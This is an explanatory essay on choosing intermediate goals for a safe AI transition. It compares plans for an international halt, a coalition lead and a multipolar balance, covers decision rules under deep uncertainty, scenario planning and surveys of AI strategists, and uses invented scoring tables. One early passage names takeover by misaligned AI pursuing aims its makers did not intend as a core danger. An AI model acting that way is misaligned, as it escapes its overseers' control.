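# Intermediate goals and milestones on the path to a safe AI transition

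## What an intermediate goal is and why strategists look for them

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that do nearly all intellectual work better than people can. The period in which such systems arrive is often called the AI transition, and people who plan for it disagree about how it should go. Some want a treaty that stops the most advanced work. Some want a group of democracies to build these systems first and stay ahead. Others would spread the technology among many companies and countries so that none can dominate the rest. A law or a grant that advances one of these plans can set another back.

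An intermediate goal is narrower than an overall plan for a safe AI transition but broader than any single project. Examples include protecting advanced AI systems from theft by foreign spies and giving governments staff who can test those systems. Strategists look for such goals because nobody knows which plan is right, and many decisions can't wait until somebody does. Foundations have money to give out this year. A graduate who chooses a ministry over a laboratory may need a decade to gain any influence there. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the dilemma legislators face, in which too much regulation could forfeit the benefits of AI and too little could end in disaster.

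Meanwhile, AI keeps improving. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could hardly write one sensible line of software, but now produce most of the code at the leading AI firms. CFG, a European think tank, sees a "strategic trap" here, in which each possible future requires a different response, so a government that bets heavily on one is unprepared for the others. A goal that would help under several plans looks like a way out, if such goals exist.

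### Models, weights and compute

Many of the proposed goals concern either the numbers that make up an AI system or the machines that produce those numbers.

The behaviour of a modern AI model comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training starts with weights that do nothing useful and adjusts them, using huge quantities of text and other data, until the model performs well. The weights are stored as enormous computer files, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so today's frontier model will soon be ordinary.

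Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that users can remove such a model's safeguards. A rival who can't get a model's weights can still copy its abilities through distillation, which means asking the model questions on a large scale and training a new model on the answers.

Compute means the chips and data centres that do the calculating, or the amount of calculation they perform. Developers need it to train a model, and need more whenever customers use the model. Only a few companies design AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), most existing chips sit in data centres the size of small cities that use entire power plants' worth of electricity. Compute is therefore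 fairly easy to count, and much easier to find than a stolen copy of a model's weights.

### Three dangers and three plans

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, maps nine high-level plans and assesses each against the same three dangers. The first is a takeover by powerful misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The second is war, if countries competing over AI come to fear what a rival will do once it is ahead. The third is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI to do what once required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. Other lists are longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks human extinction is the likely default outcome, adds misuse in its *Summary* (2026), for instance by terrorists who want a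 biological weapon.

Three contrasting plans show how far apart the answers are:

- Under an international halt, which MIRI favours, governments would build an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to monitor and shut down dangerous AI work everywhere, and would then probably use it to stop frontier development for a long time.
- Under a coalition lead, which Anthropic favours, the United States and its allies would deny China advanced chips, stay 12 to 24 months ahead and use that position to set the rules.
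- Under a balance among many actors, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposes in a scenario called Plan A, companies in many countries would advance slowly and openly towards superintelligence, with a US–China agreement that each side can check and, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, with everything public except the weights.

These three routes conflict, so people cannot follow them side by side. In a US national project, Washington would race to superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. MIRI considers this too dangerous to be a viable response. Anthropic's proposal is milder and includes safety talks with Chinese experts, but it still depends on staying ahead. Anthropic worries that if Chinese laboratories catch up, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing. Plan A accepts parity and relies on inspections to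 relieve that pressure. Anthropic and Plan A therefore disagree partly about whether inspections can work well enough between governments that do not trust each other.

Much of the rest depends on facts that nobody has yet. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three similar strategies and finds that their ranking changes with how much time is left before very powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to align. Cooperative development does best if there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable if time is short or alignment is moderately hard, particularly where international cooperation looks unlikely, though it also carries the most risk of its own. A global moratorium may become necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, though it is also the least achievable of the three, which its supporters do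 not really dispute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted terms for a halt and conceded that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Strategists call an open question a crux when its answer would change which plan a person favours. The difficulty of alignment is one such crux. More argument is unlikely to settle it. That will probably take years of research, or the arrival of the AI systems themselves.

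### From final aim to single project

The usual definition comes from a late 2022 survey of specialists in the field by the think tank Rethink Priorities. The survey defined an intermediate goal as "any goal for reducing extreme AI risk that's more specific and directly actionable" than something like reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, but less specific than a particular intervention. To illustrate this level of specificity, it gave two examples from global health and development: better or cheaper malaria vaccines, and higher literacy in Sub-Saharan Africa. Both are too broad to be a single team's project, but specific enough that people can design projects around them.

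The same survey defined a theory of victory as the main, high-level plan by which humanity could plausibly manage the development and use of very powerful AI and get lasting good outcomes. An intermediate goal is one level below that. The table follows one example, taken mostly from Plan A, through each level.

| Step | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final aim | The result that the whole effort is for | Humanity comes through the arrival of very powerful AI with lasting good results |
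| Theory of victory | A high-level plan for getting that result | The United States and China slow down together under an agreement that each can check |
| Intermediate goal | A more specific aim that many projects could serve | Each side can verify what the other's data centres are doing |
| Milestone | An observable state of affairs showing that the goal is wholly or partly met | Monitoring equipment that both governments trust is running in one large data centre in each country |
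| Intervention | A single piece of work | A grant to engineers who are building the equipment |

The milestone is only an illustration, but the grant in the bottom row has real counterparts. The essay *Introducing Plan A* was written by someone who had recently recommended grants to organisations developing this kind of equipment and who also contributed some of the plan's text. It estimates that the equipment will take one to two years to get ready.

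Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. The engineers might finish their device, but both governments might refuse to install it. Or both might install it, and the agreement might still collapse over something unrelated to AI. This is why it helps to keep milestones separate from interventions. A funder who counts only finished projects can report steady progress even when nothing has changed in any data centre.

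Verification, the middle row of the table, is useful for more than the plan above it. A halt needs verification too, and MIRI includes close monitoring of advanced chips among the ways to enforce one. MIRI adds that the infrastructure could take years to build, so there is a case for starting before anyone has agreed to halt. Someone undecided between a halt and a balance can work on verification because both plans need it. The case for verification is weaker if the plan is for a coalition to hold a lead. Anthropic wants Washington to close the loopholes through which Chinese laboratories get American chips, which requires knowing where chips end up but not necessarily what a rival is computing on them.

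The definition depends on what people hope to achieve with a goal, so a goal can fit the definition and still do harm when somebody reaches it.

### How the search began

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, faced this problem early. It began making grants on AI in 2015, and Luke Muehlhauser later led its work on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how AI affects society.

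Muehlhauser's 2020 post *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* gives an example from nuclear weapons of what such work could achieve. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it began to break up in 1991. Two foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, had funded a task force on proliferation, and its report reached Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then created a programme that helped eliminate more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Few people needed persuading that securing stray warheads would be good, but Muehlhauser could not say the same of most goals proposed for AI.

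Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give the advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum by growing economies, or it might leave too little time to develop safeguards. In both cases, a grant might fail, but it was also unclear whether success would be good or bad, which Muehlhauser called sign uncertainty.

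A funder should care about the risk of harm because it can greatly reduce a grant's expected benefit. In Muehlhauser's example, a grant of $1 million has a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. Now suppose the grant has a 30 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 30 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The chance of success is still 40 per cent, but the expected benefit falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 10 units, at a cost of $100,000 each.

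In 2021 Muehlhauser gave a more detailed diagnosis, this time for readers who already knew the field, and named three bottlenecks:

- Very few people shared the funder's concern with the very long-run future, perhaps a few thousand worldwide, and fewer still had the skills and interest to work on AI governance.
- Nobody had enough strategic clarity, or enough ability to forecast, to know which intermediate goals were worth their cost or even did more good than harm.
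- It was hard to carve out research projects on that question which people without the same long-run concern could carry out.

These three problems made each other worse. With a trusted list of goals, the funder could have paid anyone who was good at pursuing them, whatever their philosophy, and the shortage of like-minded people would have mattered less. But drawing up the list seemed to require those same people. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidate goals with veterans of the field and found very little consensus, possibly less than a few years earlier, even on whether faster or slower AI progress was safer. He therefore advised individuals to build skills and credibility so that they would be in a position to help when the decisive years came. He guessed that those years would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

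One commenter, who worked on policy, thought this was too gloomy and that hardly anyone had tried. Fields such as forestry and technology policy had standard methods for planning under long-term uncertainty, but the commenter had seen almost no sign of them in AI governance, with no published lists of goals and very few scenario exercises. Staff at several research institutes had said that such policy research was somebody else's job. The commenter had also found it fairly easy to name a goal that looked safe: making sure the people with influence over AI are well equipped to make good decisions when it matters.

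Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of such work existed in private, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. Even the goal of better-equipped decision-makers had no consensus behind it, though critics often objected that it would make little difference rather than that it would do harm. If the main objection to a goal is that its effect may be too small, a funder can weigh it like any other grant.

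The commenter had a point about neglect, at least in published work. Within two years, Open Philanthropy had commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey, which asked people in the field about 53 candidate goals, and Delaney and colleagues later looked for policy objectives that hold up across their nine visions. Muehlhauser's pessimism about agreement has also proved fairly accurate. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, quotes his questions from 2020 and reports that agreement about the worst risks has grown and evidence about them has started to arrive, but that experts still disagree about how policy would affect them. The funder now backs work to make AI capabilities visible to outsiders, develop safeguards, and build up the people and institutions that would have to respond. Most of that is compatible with any of the three plans. But Berger and Oehlsen also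 write that democracies must keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian states, a goal that supporters of a balance have reason to doubt.

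## What it means for a goal to hold up across strategies

Supporters of a halt, a coalition lead and a balance could all call the same goal robust and mean different things by the word. At least four claims go by that name:

- The goal helps under every strategy.
- The goal never does serious harm, whichever strategy the world follows.
- The goal is a precondition, so most strategies fail without it.
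- The goal has the highest expected value, meaning the best average result when each possibility counts in proportion to its probability.

A goal can pass one of these tests and fail another. A useless goal passes the test of never doing serious harm. A precondition may achieve nothing by itself. For example, all three plans depend on knowing roughly where the advanced chips are, but a list of locations makes nobody safer until somebody acts on it. The goal with the highest expected value may be a gamble that helps enormously under one plan and does damage under the others.

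People usually call a goal robust if it helps, or at least does no harm, under most plausible strategies and futures. This definition is loose because people can disagree about which strategies and futures are plausible and how many of them count as "most."

### Four goals under three plans

In this invented example, all four goals cost the same. Each number shows how much good reaching a goal would do if the world followed a given plan, with negative numbers for harm.

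| Goal | Halt | Coalition lead | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab security | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Government expertise | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Widening one country's lead | −2 | 5 | −1 |
| Open release of weights | −3 | −2 | 3 |

Decision theorists have long had rules for choosing from a table like this when nobody knows which column will come true. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, was already comparing such rules by the axioms behind them. Four matter here:

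- Dominance: one goal dominates another if it does at least as well under every plan and better under at least one.
- Best worst case, or maximin: find each goal's lowest score, then choose the goal whose lowest score is highest.
- Smallest maximum regret: a goal's regret under a plan is the gap between its score and the best score that any goal on the list gets under that plan. Find each goal's largest regret, then choose the goal for which it is smallest.
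- Expected value: multiply each score by the probability of that plan, add up the results and choose the highest total.

Under the coalition plan, for instance, the best available score is 5 and security scores 3, so the regret for choosing security is 2. The next table gives the rest, listing regrets in the order halt, coalition lead, and balance.

| Goal | Expected value, equal weights | Expected value, 70% on coalition lead and 15% on each other plan | Worst case | Regrets | Largest regret |
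|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab security | 2.33 | 2.70 | 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Government expertise | 1.67 | 1.85 | 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| Widening one country's lead | 0.67 | 3.05 | −2 | 5, 0, 4 | 5 |
| Open release of weights | −0.67 | −1.40 | −3 | 6, 7, 0 | 7 |

Security dominates expertise, but it doesn't dominate the lead, which does better under the coalition plan. The choice between security and the lead therefore depends on how the plans are weighted. With equal weights, security scores 2.33 and the lead 0.67. With 70 per cent of the weight on the coalition plan and the rest split evenly between the other two, the lead scores 3.05 and security 2.70, even though the lead does harm under both of those other plans. With the same even split, the lead overtakes security when the coalition plan's weight reaches about 64 per cent.

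The more robust goal can therefore have the lower expected value. Somebody who assigns 70 per cent probability to the coalition plan, with good grounds, loses 0.35 units on average by choosing security, but reduces the largest possible regret from 5 to 2. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how much the person trusts the 70 per cent figure. If they would accept any figure from 50 to 80 per cent, either choice could have the higher expected value.

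Equal weights depend on how the planner divides up the plans, so they are not a neutral choice for someone without a view. Suppose the planner splits the coalition plan into four versions with different members but the same scores. There are now six plans, and with equal weights the lead beats security by 2.83 to 2.67, even though only the list has changed. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives a similar reversal. He then proves that no rule, whether or not it uses averages, can be unaffected by such splitting and also satisfy dominance and three other conditions that most people would accept, such as transitivity. A claim that a goal helps under seven of nine plans therefore depends partly on how the planner drew up the list.

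The cautious rules can also give odd results. Maximin ties security and expertise at 1, although security dominates expertise. A goal's regret depends on which other goals are on the list. Adding a fifth goal worth 10 under the coalition plan and −10 under the other two would raise security's largest regret to 7 and leave the lead's at 5. The lead would then win on regret, even though hardly anybody would choose the fifth goal.

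### Robust decision making under deep uncertainty

A field outside AI studies choices of this kind. Its practitioners speak of deep uncertainty when people can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood, or cannot agree on how the system works or which results matter most. The best-known method, robust decision making, comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today will serve long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They define a robust strategy as one with "small regret over a wide range of plausible futures".

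*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the method with a climate policy study by Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. The analysts built a computer model of people and firms making energy decisions, set a plausible range for each uncertain number in it, and used a search algorithm to choose 1,611 combinations of values to represent the full range. They then found the five numbers that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and measured each policy's regret in every resulting future. Finally, they looked for counterexamples among the futures they had left out.

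They found a set of conditions rather than a single best policy. The combined policy can do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differ and either the technology brings increasing returns to scale or people learn about it by adopting it. Planners can then watch for those conditions or debate them. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes a similar approach for AI, using thousands of generated scenarios instead of a few likely ones. The hard part would be building a model of the AI transition that deserves any trust, because there are decades of data on energy use but none on superintelligence.

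Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that the idea itself brings probabilities back in unnoticed, because saying that a policy does well over a "wide range" of futures requires a way to measure the range. An older rule, which inspired RAND's, makes the problem easy to see. The planner considers every possible way of dividing probability among the plans and chooses the option that comes out best under the largest share of these divisions. In the invented example, security comes out best under 79 per cent of them, the lead under 14 per cent and open release under 7 per cent. Nobody has explicitly estimated a probability, but the calculation treats all the divisions as equally important, which is itself an assumption about what is likely.

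Mogensen and Thorstad think a defender of the method may be able to answer the doubt by arguing that, if the evidence is too thin for any one division to be the correct one, a measure of how many divisions favour an option is not a probability. They find the doubt harder to answer when the range consists of futures, because exactly one future will happen. They also note that the method has no track record, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made this way.

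The main alternative is to estimate the probabilities anyway. For climate policy, the philosopher John Broome advises making the best available guess and maximising expected value. The objection is that a policy that looks best on one guess may be disastrous on another that the evidence doesn't exclude. *How to think about an uncertain future* accepts expected value for comparing health charities with good evidence behind them, but treats it as often unsuitable for long-term planning. AI strategy is much closer to long-term planning than to comparing such charities.

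Robustness also has many competing measures. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, trace the differences between these measures to three choices an analyst makes: whether to use raw scores, regrets or a pass mark; whether to count every future or only the extreme ones; and how to combine the results for those futures into one number. They tested this on water supply in Adelaide, the running of an Italian lake and flood protection on an imaginary Dutch river. *How robust is a robust policy?* applies five measures to European energy policy and recommends using more than one. In the invented table, security comes first or joint first on every measure except the average that puts 70 per cent of the weight on the coalition plan, so the choice of measure matters little there unless someone has a strong view about the future.

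### Are robust goals just mild ones?

A sceptic could say that some goals hold up across strategies only because they change so little. Government expertise, for example, scores 2, 2 and 1, and no plan's success depends on it. If the danger is extinction, achieving a dozen such goals might leave everyone slightly better prepared but still not prevent it.

Regret answers part of this. A goal with no effect would score 0 under every plan. Its worst case is better than the lead's, so a planner who cares only about avoiding harm would prefer it. But its regrets are 3, 5 and 3, so its largest regret is 5, the same as the lead's. A planner who looks at regret therefore counts uselessness as a failure. A robust goal also doesn't have to be mild. Under a halt, security does more good than any other goal in the table.

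Mogensen and Thorstad offer another reply, that one could first keep only the goals with acceptable results across the range, then choose among them on other grounds, starting by removing any that another goal dominates. In the table, that step would remove expertise. A funder with several grants to make can also combine goals. If their effects add up, security and the lead together score 1, 8 and 0, so the pair does no net harm under any of the three plans, although the lead alone does harm under two.

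The objection still has some force. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, suggests preferring projects that support several theories of victory when no theory is clearly best. If few or no such projects exist, it suggests going "all in" on one theory or a small compatible group. Someone convinced that only a halt can prevent extinction has little reason to spend ten years on work that is fairly useful whatever happens.

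### Robust across what, and for whom

The columns of the invented table are plans, which people choose, but the outcome also depends on facts that planners can't choose, such as how difficult alignment is. A goal can hold up across plans but not across different possibilities for these facts, or the reverse. For example, the lead's score of 5 under the coalition plan might be an average of 12 if alignment turns out to be easy and −2 if it turns out to be hard. Even a committed supporter of the coalition plan would then have to ask how robust the goal is.

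Convergence Analysis judges a theory of victory by whether it works across all plausible states of the world, and a project by how many theories of victory it supports. It adds that a robust theory will probably be a set of conditional instructions, with one course of action if alignment proves easy and another if it proves hard. If everyone had a plan like that, some of the disagreement between plans would become disagreement about facts, such as how hard alignment is.

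The boundary also depends on who is asking. Whether the United States and China reach an agreement is a choice for two governments, but a small foundation has to treat it as largely outside its control. The 70 per cent in the example is ambiguous for the same reason. It could be the probability that the world will follow the coalition plan, or a person's confidence that the plan is right. Someone who thinks a halt is wisest but a coalition lead is far more likely would want goals that do some good if a coalition leads.

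A goal's scores also depend on whose values are used to assign them. Lempert and colleagues wanted a robust strategy to do well by different measures of value as well as in different futures. Mogensen and Thorstad leave out the different measures of value for simplicity, which is reasonable in a paper on decision theory, but AI strategists can't really do the same. An American official might give better protection of American model weights a positive score under all three plans, while a Chinese official who fears American dominance might score it below zero under the coalition plan. People who describe a goal as robust have usually scored it from a single point of view, often that of Washington or London, and should say so.

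### Scenario planning

Scenario planning tests goals against different possible futures without first predicting which one will happen. Convergence Analysis recommends it because forecasts about AI have a poor record. Experts disagree widely, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, skilled forecasters and specialists argued for months about the risk of extinction from AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

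The planner begins by choosing strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which policy is best, such as the time until very powerful AI and the difficulty of alignment. The planner gives each parameter a few possible values, and each combination of values is a scenario. For example, three possible arrival times and three levels of difficulty make nine scenarios. The planner then asks which catastrophes each strategy would prevent in each scenario, or whether it would still lead to a good outcome.

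Looking at the parameters together is important because they interact. A person might prefer powerful AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five and also prefer alignment to be easy, but the best scenario doesn't necessarily combine the two. If alignment is easy, an earlier arrival might be better because the benefits come sooner.

But the number of combinations grows fast. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for working through them by hand at around four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether European competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops, had five parameters and 486 combinations. They examined each parameter more or less separately, which kept the work manageable but missed most of the interactions between parameters. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts on each parameter and used a computer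 to find four scenarios that best captured clusters of the answers.

Convergence Analysis points out that this brings expert forecasts back into a method meant to work without them. The clusters could still be useful if experts who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive agree about what would happen if it arrived early. But that would take a lot of agreement, since 14 parameters make 91 pairs. Convergence Analysis sees scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. Few strategies work in every scenario, so the exercise mostly shows which forecasts would change the decision.

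### Sign uncertainty and vague goals

Sign uncertainty, Muehlhauser's term for not knowing whether success would be good or bad, also affects the value of pursuing a goal skilfully. More skill always helps if the goal will do between 1 and 10 units of good, but it may only increase the harm if the range is −10 to 10.

The sign can change from one plan to another, as it does for the lead in the invented table, or it can depend on facts within a single plan. Convergence Analysis gives the example of an AI accident too small to threaten humanity's future. The accident does harm, but it might also serve as a warning and improve the response to larger dangers. Other limited harms, such as misinformation made with AI, might instead leave society less able to respond to anything else. The example shows how hard it can be to tell whether even a plainly harmful event is good or bad overall, though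 it would be reckless to welcome accidents on this basis.

An average can hide this problem. A goal that is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 of harm has an expected value of 0, the same as a goal with no effect. But if research could reveal in advance whether the first goal would do good or harm, a funder could pursue it only when it would help, which raises the expected value to 5. Studying the goal with no effect would gain the funder nothing.

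A vaguely worded goal can also look robust when it isn't. The earlier scores of 2, 2 and 1 for government expertise could have come from three people, each scoring the version of the goal they like best. The supporter of a halt might picture inspectors who can tell when a company has crossed a line. The supporter of a coalition lead might picture a defence agency that helps the country's best laboratory stay ahead. The supporter of a balance might picture a public office that tests models and publishes the results. These are three different goals, and the defence agency might well score −2 under a halt.

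Convergence Analysis lists expanding the capabilities of AI governance organisations as an example of a project that supports several theories of victory. This example has the same problem, because some of those organisations want a halt and others want to win a race. Asking for a milestone can reveal such differences early. "Forty government testers who have access to unreleased models and publish what they find" will probably have fewer supporters than "government expertise", but those supporters will want the same thing.

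## What surveys of AI strategists show and cannot show

If planners can't settle by argument which intermediate goals are robust, they can at least ask the people who have thought about them longest. The main attempt to do this is the survey that gave the field its definition of "intermediate goal". Rethink Priorities sent it in October and November 2022 to 229 people it believed knew the field well, and 107 answered. Respondents described their theory of victory, said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, and suggested goals missing from the list. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and said when they expected AI powerful enough to transform society.

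The public announcements, including Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, describe the questions but give no rating for any of the 53 goals. At first, readers had to request access to a folder with a summary of the results and follow a policy on sharing them. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed, but kept the policy. The policy makes the ratings hard to use in public debate, although they are now fairly easy to read.

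The survey results are also old, as the survey closed shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of the organisers later warned that events since then had created new opportunities to influence policy and that the list might have some odd omissions. Readers have mostly valued it as an overview. One newcomer said it showed how much there was to work on, and two training programmes put it on their reading lists.

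### Approval ratings

Other surveys publish their figures but cover different questions. *New Survey*, published by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues in 2023, reported what 51 experts thought AI laboratories should do. The researchers, who worked mainly at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had invited 92 people from laboratories, universities and civil society. The survey listed 50 practices, and on average 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed that laboratories should adopt each one. Only 4.5 per cent of all ratings expressed disagreement. Support reached 98 per cent for assessing a model's risks before release, testing it for dangerous capabilities and commissioning outside audits. The most opposed practice, with 16.2 per cent disagreeing, was to avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing one.

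The broad agreement among respondents is good evidence that they shared a minimum standard, but it shows little about their priorities, because they did not have to give up one practice to get another. A laboratory that could adopt only ten of the 50 practices would still have to choose among many that nearly everyone liked.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to asking about effects. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, such as disruption of critical services. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70 to 91 per cent agreement depending on the risk. But the experts were asked to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it, so their answers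 are less useful to someone deciding whether to fund competent regulators.

### Trade-offs

A blogger ran a rougher, informal poll that did force people to choose. It was for readers with experience in AI alignment, particularly in making grants, who were asked to value various goods relative to one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 replies. In the combined answers, a five-point improvement in US AI policy was worth about the same as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, 13 technical AI academics or 32.5 good video explainers.

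One reader found this implausibly low. The US government can make binding rules for all the leading laboratories and many of the hardware suppliers, and has a $6 trillion budget. The reader, who admitted to being biased, thought the respondents greatly overrated the alignment community compared with the government. Another reader replied that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential, so a grantmaker with $8 million might well buy that much improvement.

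Part of the dispute was about what "five points" meant. The blogger had defined it as moving the centre of the range of possible US policies from the 50th percentile to the 55th, with each respondent judging what counted as good. Someone who thinks that policies near the middle of the range all lead to similar results should place a low value on that shift, however powerful they think the government is. The blogger also compared respondents who had technical experience with those who had policy experience and found no interesting difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that technical respondents were just favouring their own work, though all the respondents read the same blog.

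### Security priorities

Two more recent surveys rate security work in enough detail to show how much a ranking depends on the method. For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research and got 53 responses. A high rating for importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and one for tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

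Security goals often scored well on importance but badly on tractability. For example, protecting weights and the keys that unlock them averaged 4.50 out of 5 for importance but 3.25 for tractability. The lower score means that $10 million may not achieve much, not that the goal is a poor one. A government with a much larger budget could read the same scores as a reason to act.

Respondents rated only the areas they knew, so each area received about five assessments on average. The top-ranked area, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. All but one of the 53 respondents thought at least one area was both important and tractable, but this result means less because people were mostly rating their own fields.

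Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, covered policy as well as engineering. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of 68 projects from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how the scoring guide had described them. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing work on it. They calculated cost-effectiveness as:

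average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness have little in common. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, with a score of 46.89, but scored only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security guides and training materials ranked first for cost-effectiveness, with 2.29, but scored only 8.75 for importance. The only two projects in both top tens were a set of methods for auditing AI companies' security and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

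The conversion gives great weight to a few high ratings. The published average and spread for the deterrence strategy fit only one set of ratings: four fives, two fours, two threes and a two. If one of the fives had been a four, the average would have fallen to 36.89 and the strategy would have dropped from first place to seventh.

An average can also hide opposition. Suppose ten people rate two projects. All ten give the first a four, which counts as 10, so it averages 10. Three give the second a five, which counts as 100, and seven give it a one, which counts as −10, so it averages (3 × 100 − 7 × 10) ÷ 10 = 23. The second project ranks higher even though seven of the ten people gave it the only rating that counts as negative. No real project on the list was this divisive, but the deterrence strategy divided the raters more than most. Its standard deviation on the original scale, a measure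 of how widely ratings spread around their average, was 1.12, compared with 0.89 for the typical project. Sharing intelligence about threats with laboratories scored almost as high, at 46.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.67, so someone looking for a robust goal should probably prefer it.

The study also discloses a commercial conflict of interest. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells some of the security testing and auditing the study recommends. But the workshop participants supplied the importance scores, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether the authors' interests had influenced the recommendations.

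### Experts with other backgrounds

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi on AI governance in Europe. A policy Delphi is a survey in several rounds that aims to map disagreement rather than produce a single answer. Of the 203 people invited in 2024, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Most were academics, think-tank staff or EU policymakers, and very few came from industry.

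These experts had different worries from people who focus on extinction. Asked to pick up to three risks to democratic societies, 55 per cent chose the concentration of power in AI companies and 23 per cent chose the safety and security of advanced systems. They also rated the desirability and likelihood of some outcomes separately. Strong global governance by the end of the decade was desirable to 86 per cent, but only 28 per cent thought it likely. If they had rated only desirability, it would have looked like an obvious goal.

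The panel considered six ways to keep EU regulation effective as AI changes. Giving enforcement authorities enough resources came first. Supervised schemes for trying out new products came last, even though the EU increasingly relies on them.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 American national security experts between late April and mid-July 2026. According to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 85 per cent wanted oversight to come first. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the experts also feared Washington's dependence on the AI industry's expertise could let companies shape the rules in their favour. One respondent, quoted in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, said policymakers had "no independent capacity for evaluation".

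The European and American surveys both found support for giving authorities more capacity of their own. Agreement between such different groups is better evidence than another poll of the same AI strategists would be. But both groups include people who work in or near government, who may be inclined to think government needs more resources.

Larger surveys tend to collect forecasts rather than views on goals. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. More than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented, but this forecast doesn't show which remedy to pursue.

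*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities at about 22 per cent over five years if current practices continued, and about 12 per cent if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The survey didn't specify those efforts, so each expert could imagine different policies, and the results don't show which goals would reduce the risk. A risk's rank also depended on the question asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth when those with relevant expertise rated severity.

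### One person's ranking

Rethink Priorities also commissioned a review by one person, Michael Dickens, who spent three months on it and covered 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations. Dickens recommends talking to policymakers about extinction risk, writing legislation to reduce it, training AI models to be more considerate of animals, and planning for animal welfare after very powerful AI arrives.

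In the review, Dickens prefers advocacy to technical research mainly because advocacy is more neglected. AI companies and philanthropists already spend heavily on technical safety research, and Dickens cites an estimate that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. Research also takes time to produce useful results, and Dickens thinks there may not be much time left.

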